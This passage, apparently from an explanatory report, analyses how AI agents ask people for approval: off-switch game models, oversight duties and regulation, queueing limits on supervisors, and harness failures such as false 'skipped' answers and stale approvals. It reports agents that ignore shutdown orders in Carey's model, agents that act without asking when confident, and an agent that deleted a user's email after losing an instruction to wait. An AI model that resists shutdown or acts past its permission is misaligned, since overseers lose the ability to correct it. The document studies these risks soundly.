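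In the original model, the person makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 10, our manager would approve 73% of the good orders and 12% of the bad ones, and asking would be worth about 3.4. As β grows, the approval probability approaches 50% for good and bad orders alike, and the value of asking approaches −1, which is worse than stopping.

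Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the child is a poor judge of it. Although an overconfident agent is hard to correct, they also warn designers against making an agent as uncertain as possible to make it ask, because an agent with too little confidence is of little use.

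The result still matters in current debates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled will count a human override as a loss, whatever the goal is. It concedes that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this, because the agent then learns from being switched off that carrying on would have been bad by its own standards.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

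The game assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person and has accurate beliefs about how likely each outcome is. It also assumes that the person's answer reflects what they want, that asking itself has no downside, that there is only one round, and that the agent can learn what the person wants only by asking. Later work removes these assumptions, and in several cases the agent stops asking.

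Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers the possibility that a person's answer misleads the agent. An assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more. If her answer misrepresents her wishes with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε passes about 1.2%, this falls below 40, and Rob does better to book without asking.

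An unreliable manager gives the purchasing agent a reason to stop, because acting is worth −2. Rob expects the action to be good, so he has a reason to go ahead when Alice is unreliable. Poor answers are therefore more dangerous when the agent is confident, which is also when a badly calibrated agent does the most damage.

Neth distinguishes deferring, where the agent does what the person says, from learning, where the agent listens to the person and then makes its own choice. In this model, learning never makes Rob worse off on average if asking has no downside, but with ε at 2% Rob would book no matter what Alice said. Waymo's software learns from its staff in this sense, while the manager who answers "no" expects the purchasing agent to defer.

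The person and the agent may each know something that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a person who wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has code written for one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

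| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is newer. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational person, always asking isn't the best policy here.

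The example depends on the agent asking a question that conveys very little. If the agent could say which code it had, the person would approve only the matching combinations, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Partial improvements are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues also find cases in which the agent defers less when the person is better informed.

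In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave add more rounds and a penalty for asking. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent learns that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good, so it gains by staying on. Allowing the person to answer "wait" fixes this, because an order to shut down then means that the other action isn't worth trying either. If asking takes up the person's attention and the agent's time, the best agent will sometimes act without asking, and Freedman and Gleave doubt that it still counts as fully deferential.

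Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops the assumption that the designers described the person's interests correctly. In his example, a programming error reverses part of the agent's goal in a tenth of cases, and the error matters in half of those, or 5% overall. The agent then takes an action worth −50 to the person and ignores the order to shut down, because it calculates that the action has high value. These few cases are enough to make the game a loss for the person on average. When Carey hard-coded the agent to shut down on command, the person had a strategy worth 0.9 on average. This benefit disappeared if the agent could avoid the situations in which the shutdown command worked.

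Carey's result is a strong argument for gates, because the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask only if its designers have got its goal roughly right. A hard-coded stop works even if they haven't, provided the agent can't get around it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build the priority into the agent's goals by ranking the task below deference and keeping the switch accessible. He proves that this works in a version of the game with hidden information, but someone would still have to build an agent that has those goals.

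It's unclear how far any of this describes current agents. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The game explains why an agent might ask and when a sensible agent wouldn't, but a particular model's behaviour comes from its training and has to be measured.

### The case for agents that stop themselves

Anthropic describes agent-initiated calls as an important form of oversight in their own right. It argues elsewhere that an agent will keep meeting questions its plan didn't cover. The agent can settle many of them through research, but others are matters of preference that only the user can decide, and often only the agent is in a position to notice them.

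This argument is persuasive up to a point, since calls can alert people to problems that no rule covers and that a busy manager would miss. An agent that doesn't fully defer may still be fairly safe. In most of the failures Freedman and Gleave examine, the agent waits for more information or acts cautiously. It rarely carries out the plan the person has just rejected.

If an agent makes no calls, the manager cannot tell whether it had no doubts or failed to recognise a serious one. By contrast, the manager can infer from a lack of requests at a gate on large orders that no agent has tried to place one, assuming that the rule works. Calls are therefore a useful addition to gates and a working stop control, but a risky replacement for them. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight will need new ways to monitor agents after release and better ways for people and agents to manage risk together.

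### Who takes the blame

Suppose the manager approves the 40,000-dollar order and the parts don't fit. The company's records contain an approval with the manager's name on it, but are less likely to include the supplier the agent dropped or the three other questions the manager was dealing with at the time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that Yue, the person nearest to the OpenClaw failure, publicly called it her own "rookie mistake". She had some reason to, since she gave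 the agent access to her real inbox, but other people designed a product in which compaction could remove an instruction to wait.

It can also happen that nobody is blamed. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who calls it "accountability laundering" when companies respond to a failure by saying that the algorithm did it. Crawford wants an audit of the whole chain to show what went wrong and who was responsible.

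The five powers suggest a fairer way to divide responsibility. A manager who saw the facts, had time and approved a bad order should answer for that decision. If the agent never asked, responsibility belongs to whoever chose to rely on it to ask. If the agent ignored a refusal, responsibility belongs to whoever left the refusal unenforced. Mitchell and colleagues think current practice is far from this, because the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are advised to double-check the output but have hardly any tools for doing so.

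*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* spreads the duties more widely. Developers should build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and request human input, and the organisations that deploy agents should choose where people step in. If one agent passes work to others, whoever orchestrates them should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this law for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit but probably not an ordinary purchasing agent. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the Act requires that people be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene, override or reverse it. A system in which the person can act only when the agent asks would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August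 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies need to check which date applies to their system.

Some developers are writing similar duties for the models themselves. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even a model that had learned the code well would be enforcing the rules on itself, so a manager would still want a stop control that works when the model doesn't cooperate.

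## How waiting for a person limits a system of agents

A purchasing agent needs about 3 minutes of the manager's time after every 30 minutes of work. This is a light burden for a manager with one agent. With twenty agents, each one is stopped half the time, even if the manager answers questions without a break.

### Where the time goes

The person spends only part of the response time working on the question. Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 how long the factory can wait for a delivery.

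1. Noticing: the manager is on the phone and sees the message at 10:12.
2. Queueing: two other agents asked earlier, and answering them takes until 10:18.
3. Regaining context: the manager needs a minute to recall what this purchase is for.
4. Deciding: the answer itself takes 90 seconds of thought.
5. Replying: the manager writes the answer and sends it at 10:21.

The agent has waited 21 minutes for 3 minutes of work. A better screen that halved the last three steps would save 90 seconds on this question. It would also shorten the wait in the queue by 3 minutes, because the two earlier questions would take half as long.

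Research on people who supervise several drones has measured most of these parts. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides a drone's waiting into the time before the operator realises that it needs attention, the time it queues behind other drones, and the time the operator takes to regain context, decide and reply. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure regaining context separately but couldn't, because mouse clicks show when an operator selects a drone but not when they understand its situation.

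In one experiment, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Problems the supervisor hadn't noticed caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds for queueing. These unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

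Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. One version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Its users still overlooked drones that needed a new plan, although the automation should have removed most of the waiting. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. In the busier session, its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues formed.

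The comparison between versions is weak because each had only three participants. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, so their count may include time the operator spent thinking silently. A drone in the simulation could also circle until somebody looked at it, whereas an agent with a question sends a message. On the other hand, the participants had nothing to do for half an hour except watch the screen, which is true of few managers. The exact shares probably don't carry over to agents, but a company that times only how long its manager spends on each question could easily miss most of the delay.

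### How many agents one person can keep busy

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can run. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction effort, since most of it is mental and hard to time.) Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

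fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

One example is a robot that drives in a given direction until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits for a new direction. A purchasing agent that makes blocking calls does the same. It works for 30 minutes between calls (its neglect time), and each call takes 3 minutes of the manager's time (its interaction time). The fan-out, the number of agents one manager can handle, is therefore 30/3 + 1 = 11. While one agent works for 30 minutes, the manager can answer ten others.

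The table shows what happens as agents are added, assuming that every piece of work takes exactly 30 minutes, every answer takes exactly 3 minutes, and the agents' questions are evenly spaced.

| Agents | Length of one cycle | Time in the queue | Share of time each agent works | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 minutes | 0 | 91% | 9 |
| 11 | 33 minutes | 0 | 91% | 20 |
| 20 | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | 50% | 20 |
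| 40 | 120 minutes | 87 minutes | 25% | 20 |

With 20 agents and 3 minutes per answer, the manager needs 60 minutes to answer each agent once, so each agent gets one answer an hour and works for half of that hour. The manager already gives 20 answers an hour with 11 agents and can't give more, so adding agents beyond 11 increases waiting but not output.

Even 11 is too many in practice, because the manager would have to answer questions every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In this example, 70% corresponds to 7 agents.

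A company can raise the limit by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time gives the same fan-out, 21. But a longer neglect time doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can go longer without attention if it simply drives more slowly. Likewise, if the purchasing agents took an hour over the same work, the manager could keep 21 of them busy, but together they would still complete only 20 rounds of work an hour.

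Faster models lower the fan-out. If the agents did their 30 minutes of work in 10, it would fall to about 4. The manager could get by with fewer agents, but output would stay at 20 rounds an hour unless the agents also asked less often. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at a time, each of which comes back within a couple of minutes needing a decision. If each decision took him 30 seconds, his fan-out would be about 5.

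Neglect times vary a great deal. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code gives a rough idea of them, because it measured how long the agent works before it stops. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. A person could supervise many agents that each run for 45 minutes, but is more or less working alongside a single agent if it needs an answer every 45 seconds.

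An agent can also need attention before it stops. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. If a purchasing agent misreads the specification in its fifth minute, it runs for another 25 minutes before a manager who relies on a neglect time of 30 minutes finds out.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to grow with the number of robots. The person has to choose which robot to help and then work out what has happened to it since they last dealt with it. Software can make the choice automatically, but the person may then need longer to understand why it picked that robot. They think regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

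The manager's estimate of 3 minutes may therefore be too low. Nobody else can see when a person starts thinking about a question, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until performance stops improving, then calculating the interaction time from that number of robots. If the company's output levels off at 7 agents, the formula gives an interaction time of 30/(7 − 1) = 5 minutes. The manager probably spends the extra 2 minutes per question finding the right conversation and remembering what it was about.

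Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends letting some work pile up and reviewing several agents in one sitting, because returning to each one after a break takes a lot of effort. Suppose the manager spends 3 minutes on each question, 1 of which goes to getting back into purchasing after other work. Answering four questions separately then takes 12 minutes, and answering them together takes 9. However, the first agent has to wait until the other three have asked. Batching also saves less time if the four purchases have little in common, since the manager still has to learn the details of each.

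Cummings and Mitchell change the formula to include waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

The wait time includes both the time before the manager notices a problem and the time the problem spends in a queue. If the manager typically leaves a question unnoticed for 7 minutes, the fan-out falls from 11 to 30/(3 + 7) + 1 = 4, a drop of 64%. In the experiment, including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the software. The version that acted by itself unless vetoed had the smallest reduction.

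The revised formula counts each minute an agent waits as a minute of the manager's attention. That is reasonable if the manager is inattentive, but it overstates the loss if one agent waits while the manager answers another, because the manager is still doing useful work. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit and warn against using it to predict exactly how many vehicles someone can control.

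### Agents that keep working and keep asking

So far, each agent has stopped work after asking a question. An agent that makes non-blocking calls can work on other parts of its job while it waits, and may soon have another question. Suppose each purchasing agent always has other work to do and asks a question every 30 minutes on average, whether or not the manager has answered the last one.

The standard model for this situation is the M/M/1 queue. The first M means that questions arrive at random and independently of one another, the second that the time to answer each one also varies at random, and the 1 that a single person answers. (In both cases, the model uses the exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare.) If the manager can answer more questions per hour than the agents ask, the average response time is

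1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The manager can answer 20 questions an hour. Five agents ask 10 an hour between them, so the average response time is 1/(20 − 10) of an hour, or 6 minutes. That is twice the average time it takes to answer a question, even though the manager is free half the time, because some questions happen to arrive close together. Nine agents ask 18 an hour, which raises the average response time to 1/(20 − 18) of an hour, or 30 minutes. Ten agents ask questions as fast as the manager can answer them. The manager can't recover the time spent idle when no questions arrive, so the backlog tends to grow without limit.

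For a fair comparison, the agents that stop and wait should have random working and answering times too. The next table gives average response times for both kinds of agent, with working and answering times still averaging 30 minutes and 3 minutes.

| Agents | Agents that stop after asking | Agents that keep working and asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 7.1 minutes | 30 minutes |
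| 10 | 8.2 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 20 | 30 minutes | Grows without limit |

Blocking calls limit the demand on the manager because an agent that has stopped can't ask anything else. Twenty agents making blocking calls can never have more than 20 questions open, but non-blocking calls have no such limit. If 12 agents keep asking and together send 24 questions an hour to a manager who answers 20, the backlog grows by 4 every hour. After eight hours, 32 questions are waiting, which is more than an hour and a half of work.

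With five agents, the manager has time to spare, and agents that keep working while they wait get more done than agents that block, though each answer takes 1.6 minutes longer. If a company adds more blocking agents, they stand idle, which is wasteful but stable, but if it adds agents that never stop, the manager's list of unanswered questions grows every day and the answers come later and later. A company can combine the two by letting each agent have, say, two unanswered questions before it must stop.

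Response times also vary widely around these averages. In an M/M/1 queue where the manager answers questions in the order they arrive, one question in twenty takes more than three times the average. With nine agents, that means more than 90 minutes for an answer that takes 3 minutes to give. Long waits would start well before the tenth agent, which a company might add because the manager still has a little free time.

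### Several answers in a row

Some tasks need more than one answer. The purchasing agent might need approval for the shortlist of suppliers, then for the specification, the contract terms and the order. If the manager answers each request within an hour 95% of the time, all four answers are on time in 0.95⁴ = 81% of purchases. With ten approvals, the figure is 60%. To get all four on time in 95% of purchases, the manager would have to answer each one within the hour almost 99% of the time.

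This assumes that the delays are independent. If answers are usually late because the manager has a day of meetings, late answers come together. Somewhat more than 81% of purchases then have no late answers, and the rest are late at several steps.

The waits also add up. If the agent asks its four questions one after another, it can spend nearly four hours waiting even when every answer is on time. Asking all four at the start cuts that wait to at most an hour, but the chance that every answer is on time is still 81%. Many questions only become visible during the work, however, as Trinh and colleagues found with their planted gaps.

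### Nights and long waits

Human response times have a long tail, with most answers coming quickly and a few taking far longer. Waits were very uneven even in Cummings and Mitchell's study, where participants sat at their screens throughout. Waits from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, with a standard deviation of 240, and waits from queueing averaged 35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 43. When the spread is this large, a few long waits usually account for much of the total.

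Agents also have to wait when the person is off work. Suppose the manager works from 9:00 to 17:00, has only one agent and answers each question in 3 minutes during those hours. The agent asks 15 questions a day. It gets the first 14 answers in 3 minutes each, but asks the last question at 17:12, after the manager has left, and gets the answer at 9:03 the next morning. The median response time is 3 minutes, but the mean is about 66 minutes, almost all of it due to the last question. On a Friday, that question waits almost 64 hours.

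Agents that keep working overnight leave a manager more questions than agents that stop and wait for an answer. If five agents each stop at a question, the manager has five to answer in the morning, which takes 15 minutes. If they kept working and asking at the usual rate until 9:00, they would leave about 160 questions, which would take 8 hours to answer. Real agents would probably run out of work that doesn't depend on the answers before then, and would stop too.

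A colleague in another time zone could answer some questions of fact overnight, but couldn't approve the 40,000-dollar order.

### Idle sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied the same problem among its own employees, who use agents heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the main limit on what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, specifies that this figure applies to interactive sessions, where agents wait for people to give instructions, confirm results or say what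 to do next.

The most obvious objection is that the 80% is a share of clock time, so it includes hours when people were asleep unless the researchers removed nights and weekends. The effect can be large. The manager with one agent answers every daytime question in 3 minutes, but the agent works only 37.5 of the 168 hours in a week, so it is idle 78% of the time.

An overloaded manager would produce nearly the same figure. If 50 agents shared one manager who never stopped answering, each would work for 30 minutes in every 150 and be idle for 80% of the time. This second company is short of human attention, so it could hire another manager or get the agents to ask less. Neither change would help the first company much. To tell the two companies apart, we would need data on waits during working hours, or on waits with long gaps removed, as in Johnston and colleagues' figures for Codex.

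Some of the idle time may not delay any work. An agent that has finished its task and is waiting for the next instruction isn't blocked the way an agent that needs a password is. If somebody leaves a finished session open over lunch, that time may still be counted as idle.

Agents also wait for things other than people, so the time a model spends inactive is a poor measure of human delay. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another Claude session managed the run, approving the plans and starting each new agent, yet the model was working for only 26% of the night. That figure excludes tool calls, such as builds or tests in a simulated phone, and the time agents spent idle between messages. Blahunka had an agent sort the time into categories,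 and the agent estimated that it would misclassify about 10% of it. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company pays an idle employee, but a waiting agent is little more than a stored conversation. The percentage of idle time also doesn't distinguish harmless delays from harmful ones. The company may lose nothing if a question about next month's purchase waits until Monday, but it loses the price if the 40,000-dollar order waits past 17:00.

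Another part of the study better supports the claim that attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, the estimates were 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers can't read it all. They don't need to, since much of it is of no lasting interest, but somebody has to decide which parts to read, and that also takes attention.

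One engineer in the study complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whatever the problem, like children who call just as loudly about a juice box as about a cut finger. A person who can't tell from the messages which requests matter has to open each one, so every request takes longer to be noticed and waits longer in the queue.

Employees have responded by using more agents to manage their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and some that review other agents' output. Meanwhile, the engineers' code commits (saved changes to the code) rose fivefold in six months, so the agents' idle time, however long it was, didn't stop the company from producing more. Anthropic sells these agents and has an unusual workforce, so other companies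 may reach their limits at a different point.

### The San Francisco power cut

The M/M/1 formula assumes that agents ask questions independently of one another. This assumption often fails when agents do similar work in the same place, because a single event can make them all ask at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They may also request confirmation from the company's remote staff that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of the service. They had worked well during smaller power cuts.

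That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They asked for confirmation at only some of them, but the requests came close together and formed a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes videos of cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

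Waymo then suspended the service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves so that they wouldn't block emergency vehicles. The service resumed a day later.

Waymo has not said how long the cars waited, but the fan-out formula shows how a moderate rise in requests can overwhelm the staff of such a system. In February 2026, the company had about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can serve 43 cars when each car asks about once every 21 minutes. If a power cut makes requests about two and a half times as frequent, so that each car asks every 8 minutes, the assistant can serve only 17. These times are invented, and only some of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco, so assistants who normally help cars elsewhere might have been able to take some of the load.

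Blocking gave less protection here than in the purchasing example. A stopped car doesn't send new questions from the next intersection, so demand does fall. But unlike a stopped purchasing agent, the car stands in the road and delays other traffic, including other Waymo cars.

Most of Waymo's changes are meant to reduce the number of requests. The company is giving every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark intersections "more decisively", and it is revising the confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's office and keep updating its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken.

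A company with purchasing agents could use the first of these ideas. Suppose a port closes and twenty agents ask within the same minute whether a later delivery is acceptable. If the manager answers them one by one, taking 3 minutes each, the last agent waits an hour. If the same answer applies to all of them, the manager can give it once and the harness can pass it on to every agent. This works only if someone recognises that the questions have a common cause, and the answer may still be wrong for a factory about to run out of parts.

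Outside experts wanted stricter regulation as well as fewer requests. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study and later advised the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Both thought companies should have to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Backup staff would have little to do on most days, so a company has a financial reason to make its cars request help less often instead. The cars' software would then have to judge more dark intersections correctly without help.

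## How a blocking call to a person fails

When a program gets no reply from a price-lookup service, it typically waits for a set time, perhaps ten seconds, then resends the request a few times and finally reports an error. This works because a service that normally answers in half a second has almost certainly failed after ten, and because looking up a price twice does no harm. Neither reason applies when the program is waiting for a manager. Someone who usually answers in three minutes can take until the next morning without anything having gone wrong, and asking again may produce a different answer.

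### What silence can mean

Suppose the purchasing agent asks at 16:30 whether it may place the 40,000-dollar order, and by 16:45 the harness has received nothing. There are at least four possibilities:

- The manager hasn't seen the question. A reminder or a phone call would help.
- The manager has seen it and is still checking the contract. A reminder would only interrupt.
- The manager has decided against the order and closed the message without replying. Asking again reopens a decision that the manager thinks is settled.
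- The manager replied at 16:40, but the answer got lost on the way. The agent does need to ask again, unless someone can recover the first answer.

Each case calls for a different response, so a harness with one fixed rule for silence will be wrong in some of them.

In spring 2026, the coding tool Cursor could tell an agent that the user had skipped a question when the user had not responded. DevinBaillie's forum report *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes eight tests in which the agent asked questions and the user submitted no answers. Each time, the agent eventually received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The delay ranged from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and in an earlier overnight session it had been 44 seconds. Cursor's staff found that when the idle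 connection between the editor and the server dropped, the software treated the open question as an empty answer, which produced the same message as a click on "Skip".

The agent therefore could not tell a broken connection from a person's decision. Once, the message went out while DevinBaillie was typing the answers, which never reached the agent. A second user returned to a computer that had been asleep and found the questionnaire still on the screen, but the agent had already changed the files.

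DevinBaillie asked for separate messages for a timeout and a deliberate skip. Cursor instead made the agent keep waiting when the connection drops, starting in version 3.10. An earlier fix was incomplete, and a user in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* still got the false message in all three tests on version 3.7.40.

Sending the question again helps only if the manager hasn't seen it or the answer got lost. It also adds to the backlog. If five agents each ask at 13:00 and the harness repeats every question every ten minutes, a manager who returns just after 16:00 finds 95 messages about five questions.

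Repeated questions can also produce conflicting answers. Say the manager approves the order from a phone at 16:40, but the reply is delayed. The harness sends the question again, to both the manager and a colleague in finance, and at 16:48 the colleague says no because the budget is spent. A harness that follows the earlier answer places the order, and one that follows the later answer doesn't. Neither rule is based on who was entitled to decide.

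### Waiting, unknown outcome and lost executor

A proposal from August 2026 offers some vocabulary for these situations. Okutomi (2026), in *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols*, describes how software could record exchanges between people and agents. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. It is one individual's work in progress, it expires in February 2027, and Okutomi calls it intentionally incomplete. It separates three states that a simple timeout would lump together:

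- **WAITING:** the system knows what has to happen before it can continue, such as the manager's reply.
- **INDETERMINATE:** the system doesn't know whether an action has had an effect outside it.
- **ORPHANED:** the process that was carrying out the action is gone.

In the purchasing example, the order is WAITING from 16:30. The manager approves it at 16:50, the harness sends it to the supplier, and the connection breaks before a confirmation arrives. The order is now INDETERMINATE, because the supplier may or may not have received it. If the computer running the agent had crashed instead, the order would be ORPHANED.

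Under Okutomi's rule, a timeout alone isn't a failure. If the request may have had an effect outside the system despite the timeout, the system has to find out what happened before it tries again. Here that means checking the supplier's list of open orders, since resending could buy the parts twice. When a timer runs out during WAITING, the system may check again, but it can't treat the timeout as the answer.

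The draft also allows several responses to one question and keeps all of them, so a correction never erases the reply it replaces. A person can mark a reply as final, but that doesn't close the question. In the dispute between the manager and the finance colleague, a company would have a complete record of who said what but would still need its own rule for whose answer to follow. Part of the proposal is untested, because the three states exist only in Okutomi's development code.

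### Waiting without end

An agent can wait forever if its question never reaches anybody. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, lets an agent infer from the details of a case who should receive a question. According to UiPath's *Escalations*, if the agent can't find a valid recipient, the system creates the task without assigning it to anyone, which it prefers to sending it to the wrong person. The purchasing agent could get stuck like this:

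1. At 14:00 on Friday, the agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time and decides to ask the head of production.
2. The head of production left the company last month, so the system creates an unassigned task.
3. The harness saves the agent's state and waits, with no time limit.
4. On Wednesday, somebody in the factory asks where the parts are.

When a blocking call to a person goes unanswered, no step produces an error message, because the harness is working as programmed. Many frameworks have no time limit unless a developer adds one. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building an agent as a series of steps, saves the agent's state when it pauses and waits indefinitely.

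Even a person sitting in front of the screen may not realise that the agent is waiting for them. In *Freezes on "Asking Questions" During Long Runs*, from August 2026, a Cursor user reported that the loading indicator disappeared and the session appeared dead. Staff replied that the indicator stops because the agent has paused for an answer. SynapseAI's *Co-work teammate silently stalls when agent calls AskUserQuestion*, a repost of a bug report about Anthropic's desktop app, describes a different failure, in which the app never displayed a permission request. The system logged the stall after five minutes but did not notify the user.

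### Stale approval

An approval is stale if the situation has changed by the time the action runs. The price of the 40,000-dollar order expires at 17:00, so an approval given before then is stale if the agent places the order later.

1. At 16:30, the agent asks for approval, and the harness suspends the task.
2. At 16:50, the manager approves.
3. The harness has other suspended tasks to restart first and gets to this one at 17:10.
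4. The agent places the order, and the supplier's website accepts it at the list price of 46,000 dollars.

The log contains an approval followed by an order for the approved parts, and nothing looks wrong until an invoice arrives for 6,000 dollars more than the manager agreed to. The manager replied in time, but the last 20 minutes of the response time passed after the reply, so a company that measured only how quickly its managers reply would never find the cause.

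An approval can go stale in other ways. The supplier may sell out, the company may change its purchasing rules, or another agent may already have bought the same parts. The information can be out of date before the manager reads it, because the screen at 16:50 shows what the agent knew at 16:30. LangChain advises developers to recheck the price, inventory and policy after a long pause, before doing anything that has an effect.

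That detects the new price but doesn't settle whether the old approval covers it. Most managers would want to be asked again about an extra 6,000 dollars but not about an extra 10. The harness can only apply a limit that somebody has set.

### A parent that gives up first

When one agent starts another, the two may have different time limits. The parent's limit is usually based on experience with tools, but how long the subagent waits depends on a person.

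1. At 16:10, a parent agent starts a subagent to buy the parts and allows it 15 minutes.
2. At 16:15, the subagent reaches an approval gate, and a request appears on the manager's screen.
3. At 16:25, the parent's time limit runs out. It records a failure and starts a second subagent with the same job.
4. At 16:30, the second subagent reaches the gate, and the manager gets another request.
5. At 16:50, the manager takes the second request for a reminder and approves both.

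The company has now ordered $80,000 worth of parts. Nobody withdrew the first question when the parent gave up, so an answer to it could still trigger an order. A more careful manager would have noticed two requests for the same parts, one from a job recorded as failed.

To prevent this, each time limit has to be longer than the ones inside it. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, gives an ordinary tool call 90 seconds by default. If a manager took two minutes to read a contract, a call with that limit would time out as though the tool had failed. Calls that the developers class as human interaction get more time. One type allows ten minutes for approval, so the call around it gets 930 seconds (15.5 minutes), which leaves time to prepare the change and apply it. The request around that call gets 30 seconds longer than that. The model can't change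 the 930-second limit.

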